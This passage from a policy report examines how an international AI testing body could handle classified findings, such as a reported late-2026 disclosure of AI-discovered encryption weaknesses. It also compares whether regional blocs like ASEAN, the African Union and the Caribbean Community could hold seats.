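Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also allows a state to withhold any information whose disclosure it considers harmful to its essential security interests.

The EU can still regulate some security-related subjects. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU law applied to a British rule requiring telephone companies to hand over data to the intelligence agencies. Although the rule's purpose was national security, it imposed duties on companies. By the same reasoning, the EU can require a developer to test whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. The AI Act's code of practice already calls for developers of the most capable models to look at such risks.

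The EU is much less able to obtain the knowledge needed to interpret such a test. If a model correctly answers a difficult question about growing a dangerous virus, testers need to know whether the answer is already easy to find and which step has defeated earlier groups before they can judge how serious the result is. An intelligence service may know, but the AI Office cannot make it share what it knows. A national institute can at least work with its own country's service. The problem is even greater in cybersecurity, because a government that learns of a new way into foreign computers may want to use it before telling anyone.

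The nuclear agreement has a procedure for activities that states will not open to inspection. If a state wants to move safeguarded material into a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, the state and Euratom tell the IAEA. The IAEA then suspends safeguards on that material, learns the total quantity but no military secrets, and resumes its checks when the material returns to civil use.

An AI agreement could reuse the duty to notify, but it would need to adapt the rest. A kilogram of uranium is either in the submarine or in the power station, whereas a defence ministry and a bank can use copies of the same model at once, so there would be no reason to stop inspecting the civil copy. Test results that a government has classified are harder to deal with. If French experts found that a model on general sale could disable a common type of water pump, France could treat the finding as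 secret, and the AI Office would go on supervising the model without knowing about it.

The Commission's promise to stay silent on national security in the AI Convention shows how strongly governments feel about the subject. But the obstacle is only partly legal. Although the EU has rules for handling classified documents and agreements with the US and the UK on exchanging them, it has no intelligence service of its own that other governments are used to sharing information with.

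### The December 2026 disclosure

Events in one week of late 2026 showed how warnings about a dangerous AI result are passed on. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government networks and intercepts foreign communications, said that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. It urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch to newer methods sooner.

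Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid, and said it saw no immediate threat. The centre's chief technology officer said it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

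On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies whose unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had consulted the US government on "what to disclose and when", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). They would not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

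A European Commission spokesman said on 3 December that the Commission shared the NSA's concerns. HuffPost Greece reported from Brussels that the Commission called for quick adoption of its proposed Quantum Act and kept 2030 as the target for protecting critical infrastructure. The BSI called for a prompt switch to quantum-safe cryptography the same day, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026). No EU body appears to have publicly mentioned being briefed on the details. Some may have been briefed privately, but Clark and Roussi (2026), in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*, reported on 7 December that European officials feared having to rely on US intelligence agencies to judge the security of their own infrastructure.

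There is little evidence that the EU missed out because it is a bloc. The UK has shared intelligence with the US since the 1940s as part of the Five Eyes group, which also includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand but no EU country. France has its own seat in the Network and a serious intelligence service, but it is not publicly known whether France learned more than the Commission did. The briefing also changed little in the UK, which kept its existing 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

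The companies also had a reasonable motive for telling few people, since a full description would help attackers. An AI institution would need to warn members without revealing the method. Its rules could require a government that receives such a report to tell every member, within a few days, which products to replace and how urgently. The EU would be a useful recipient because the Commission could pass the instruction to 27 governments at once. The US would probably resist even a warning like this, because naming the product tells an attacker where to look. Britain could not have shared the information by itself, since intelligence services normally need the originator's permission to pass on classified intelligence.

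## Could blocs other than the EU be parties?

Most of the evidence on blocs comes from the EU, because few other blocs have joined an international body that imposes real duties. If the founders of an AI body opened membership to blocs in general, the African Union or ASEAN could apply too, but might not be able to meet the requirements. If the founders admitted only the EU, other regions would ask why it deserved special treatment. The Council of Europe took the second approach in its AI Convention, which is open to states and names the EU as the only bloc that can join.

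### What six other blocs can do

The table compares six blocs by the powers that make the EU useful as a party.

| Bloc | Can it make binding law? | Can it sign treaties? | Can it enforce them? | AI work by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union (55 members) | Some decisions bind members, but governments often do not carry them out | Yes, though members usually sign major treaties themselves | It can suspend members, and does so mainly after coups | Continental AI Strategy (2024), voluntary |
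| ASEAN (11) | Only through agreements that its governments make | Yes, but these bind ASEAN and not its members | It has a dispute procedure that members have not used | Voluntary guides, a planned safety network and a digital agreement that covers AI |
| Caribbean Community (15) | Yes, but decisions usually need national laws | Yes, though members usually sign themselves | The Caribbean Court of Justice rules on breaches | A policy roadmap backed by UNESCO (2021), no common rules |
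| Mercosur (5 active) | Decisions take effect once every member has adopted them | Yes, together with its members | Arbitrators decide, and the winner may retaliate | Statements of principle, no common rules |
| Gulf Cooperation Council (6) | It has a common customs law, which governments apply | It negotiates trade agreements as a group | Governments settle most disputes among themselves | Voluntary ethics guidance |
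| Eurasian Economic Union (5) | Yes, its commission's decisions apply directly | Yes, together with its members | Its court rules on breaches but cannot fine | No common AI law; Kazakhstan passed its own in 2025 |

Outsiders already treat some of these blocs as partners. In May 2026 ASEAN's leaders looked forward to a joint study of a free trade agreement with the Gulf Cooperation Council, according to The Star's *Asean members reaffirm rules-based order and unity at the 48th Summit* (2026). But a trade agreement mostly requires governments to lower tariffs at their own borders, which is easier to promise and check than a software company's conduct.

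On paper, the Eurasian Economic Union comes closest to the EU. But Russia has about four fifths of the union's population, while Germany, the EU's most populous member, has less than a fifth of the EU's, so other countries would probably see a Eurasian seat as a second seat for Russia.

The Caribbean Community's law is stronger than its size suggests. In 2013 its court ordered Barbados to compensate Shanique Myrie, a Jamaican whom border officers had refused entry. The judges held that a Community decision on free movement bound Barbados even though Barbados had not put it into national law. A Community decision on AI could in principle bind governments in the same way, but the Community would have to adopt one first.

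### Which blocs have used a membership clause?

The EU is the only bloc that has joined FAO or Codex, although both organizations' rules would let another one apply. Most blocs would find it hard to show that they have the lawmaking powers FAO requires.

The Common Fund for Commodities, which finances projects in developing countries that depend on raw materials such as coffee and cotton, has much easier terms. Ten blocs have joined, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement establishing the Common Fund for Commodities*. The EU ratified in 1990, and six African organisations, the Caribbean Community, the Andean Community and the Eurasian Economic Community followed between 1998 and 2009.

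Other blocs do use such clauses, but the Fund requires almost nothing of them. Under Article 4 of the treaty, reproduced in the United Nations' *Agreement Establishing the Common Fund for Commodities* (2026), a bloc has no financial obligations to the Fund and no votes. It can attend the Fund's yearly meeting, according to the Common Fund for Commodities' *Governing Bodies*, which puts the number of institutional members at nine rather than ten. The difference may come from the Eurasian Economic Community, which dissolved when the Eurasian Economic Union replaced it in 2015. Because the Community had no financial obligations to the Fund, it left no debts there for anyone else to pay.

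In December 2014, the Fund's members agreed to make entry easier still by dropping the requirement that a bloc be an organisation of "regional economic integration", though a bloc must still have competence in the Fund's field. They had planned for the change to take effect after 13 months, but because it needed every member's acceptance, it did not take effect until January 2026.

The African Intellectual Property Organization (OAPI, its French initials) is better evidence that a bloc outside Europe can take on real duties. Its 17 members are mostly French-speaking African states. A company that registers a trademark with OAPI gets one right valid in all 17, because the members have no separate national offices for this. OAPI joined a treaty on industrial designs in June 2008, according to *OAPI Joins International Industrial Designs Treaty* (2008), a notice from WIPO, the UN's intellectual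 property agency. It joined the convention on plant varieties in 2014 (Intellectual Property Watch, *African Intellectual Property Organization OAPI Joins UPOV*, 2014) and a treaty on product names linked to a place of origin in 2022 (Flora IP, *Geneva Act of WIPO's Lisbon Agreement Has a New Member*, 2022).

OAPI also joined the Madrid Protocol, under which one application can protect a trademark in many countries. It became the system's 93rd member in December 2014, according to WIPO's *OAPI Joins the Madrid System*. To join, a bloc needs an office that registers trademarks for its territory, which OAPI had, but it does not need a general power to make law.

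Even so, some African trademark lawyers argued that the accession was invalid because OAPI's founding agreement did not yet provide for international registrations. They advised clients to file directly with OAPI until a revised agreement fixed this. So although OAPI's director general had signed the papers, a company that relied on the treaty could not be sure its trademark was protected.

An AI treaty could use the Madrid test and admit any bloc that itself does the work the treaty regulates. The EU would meet this test for general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises. None of the six blocs in the table would meet it today, but a bloc that set up a joint testing laboratory might, even without wider lawmaking power. The treaty should also require proof that the bloc's own rules allow it to join, to avoid the difficulty OAPI had.

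### ASEAN

ASEAN has probably done the most on AI of the six. It issued a voluntary guide in 2024, then approved a second guide, on generative AI, and a roadmap for responsible AI in 2025. In October 2025 its leaders adopted a declaration to create the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or AI SAFE. The network will share knowledge, coordinate research and support national safeguards on a voluntary basis (*ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy). The plan was for a secretariat in Malaysia under a council of ASEAN officials (US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected Launch 2026*).

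The network has been slow to open. Malaysia's digital minister first said the headquarters would open in early 2026 (The Star, 2025, *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL*). By May, ASEAN (2026) expected it late in the year. In July, ASEAN's secretary-general still promised it "within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*), but news outlets had reported no launch by early December.

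ASEAN took longer to reach a binding agreement, but on 14 November 2026 its member states signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila, after three years of negotiation. It covers data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, and takes effect in May 2027, 180 days after signing (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). Its rules on AI may be thin. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) put AI under "emerging topics", where the aim was to set up ways for regulators to cooperate. If the final text kept to that aim, governments have a duty to discuss AI rules but not to test anything.

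Countries that are ready can start on parts of the agreement, and others can join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said this would keep ASEAN from moving at the pace of its slowest member. This approach makes sense in a region where only six governments had an explicit AI strategy, according to *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* by ERIA, a research institute that advises ASEAN. Vietnam's AI law came into force in March 2026, while several of its neighbours rely on voluntary guidance.

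The same flexibility would make ASEAN a poor party to a treaty on testing. ASEAN cannot bind its members, so its eleven governments would have to sign such a treaty themselves. They could then give the technical work to AI SAFE, much as Argentina and Brazil use their joint nuclear agency.

ASEAN's members also differ on where AI governance should happen. Seven of them have joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Singapore is the only one in the International Network. In September 2026, its foreign minister used Singapore's national speech at the UN to call for common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

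### The African Union

The African Union's governments endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It addresses safety risks and encourages each country to write its own AI policy and invest in data, computing and skills, but it is not binding.

The African Union has more formal legal power than ASEAN because its assembly of heads of state can adopt rules that bind members, but governments often ignore those rules. In 2017 Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, reported to the other leaders that the assembly had adopted more than 1,500 resolutions and that there was no easy way to tell how many of them members had carried out.

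The African Union's treaties are also slow to take effect. Its convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in Malabo in 2014, needed ratification by only 15 of the 55 members but did not reach that number until 2023.

The African Union's membership would also cause a difficulty, because it includes the Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic, which claims Western Sahara and does not belong to the UN. If the African Union cast one vote for each of its members, it would have one more vote than there are African states in the UN. FAO's way of counting a bloc's votes avoids this.

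### What small states would gain

The best argument for giving other blocs seats is that most countries cannot take part in AI testing on their own. St Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people. It is unlikely ever to employ a specialist in AI and biological weapons, and if it trained one, a developer abroad could offer a far higher salary. The Caribbean Community could hire five such specialists to serve all its members and send one to each meeting.

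Caribbean governments already share experts in this way. Since 2017 a unit of their joint public health agency has reviewed medicines and advised each government on whether to allow them. Six eastern Caribbean states share a civil aviation authority that inspects airlines and airports, which is close to what an AI inspectorate would do.

When states share a regulator, its failings can affect all of them. In 2020 the US aviation regulator found that the eastern Caribbean authority fell short of international standards, and lowered the whole group's rating. Small states might well accept the same risk for AI, because most of them would otherwise have no inspectorate.

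Whether a shared seat helps small states depends on the size of the body. The Caribbean Community's 14 independent members, which together have fewer than 20 million people, have 14 votes in the UN General Assembly. If an AI agency open to every state gave the Community a single vote instead of one per member, they would lose 13 votes. In a body of ten or twenty members, most of them would have no seat of their own, so a shared one would be a clear gain.

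### What a bloc seat could cost

Seats for blocs could also work against the countries they are meant to help. If the African Union had a seat in the International Network and Ghana applied for its own, the other members could answer that Africa was already represented. European countries face the same problem, but Germany is bound by the EU's position and has a vote on most of it. Ghana might be represented by a bloc that had adopted no position.

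Overlapping membership makes voting even harder. Kenya belongs to the African Union, the East African Community and the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa. Kenya and all three blocs are members of the Common Fund. If each bloc cast one vote for each of its member states, Kenya could be counted four times. FAO's alternative voting was designed for a single bloc and its members. A body that admitted several African blocs would have to make each state choose one bloc to vote for it on each subject. The Common Fund avoids the problem by giving blocs no votes.

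Governments care about double counting. The US stayed out of the Madrid Protocol for years, partly because the treaty gave the European Community a vote in addition to those of its member states. It joined in 2003, after the Europeans promised not to cast more votes than the Community had member states.

Compliance is a more basic problem, because a bloc that cannot bind its members could only pass on a complaint to them.

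### A seat without obligations

In September 2023 the G20, a group of the largest economies, admitted the African Union with the same status as the EU. The G20 has no founding treaty and makes no binding decisions, so the Union's weak enforcement powers matter little there. Before the Union joined, South Africa was the only African country with a permanent place.

It is hard to tell how much influence the African Union has gained from its G20 seat. In November 2025, G20 leaders meeting in Johannesburg supported an initiative to expand computing power and AI skills in Africa, but South Africa held the presidency that year and would have pushed for it anyway. The African Union's chair also changes every year, so the person who speaks for 55 governments may have attended only one summit before.

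A seat that rests on no treaty has no legal protection. A few days after the G20 summit in Johannesburg, President Trump said that the US, as the next host, would not invite South Africa in 2026, and a host could do the same to a bloc.

The International Network has taken the other approach and admitted one African state. Kenya joined as a founding member in 2024, although it did not yet have an AI safety institute. It represents only itself, so it can agree to a test without consulting 54 other governments. Its membership has still been of some use to its neighbours. In early 2025 the Network's members tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, which is also spoken in Tanzania, Uganda and eastern Congo. However, nobody has made Kenya responsible for sharing the results with those countries.

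The Network already admits the EU alongside France, and it could likewise admit the African Union's commission alongside Kenya and, once it opens, AI SAFE alongside Singapore. Each regional member's one real task would be to pass results to all its governments and bring back their questions. The rules should say that a bloc's seat never counts against an application from one of its members. If the Network later started to inspect developers, the regional members could stay on the same terms, but any state that wanted its companies' tests recognised would have to sign for itself.
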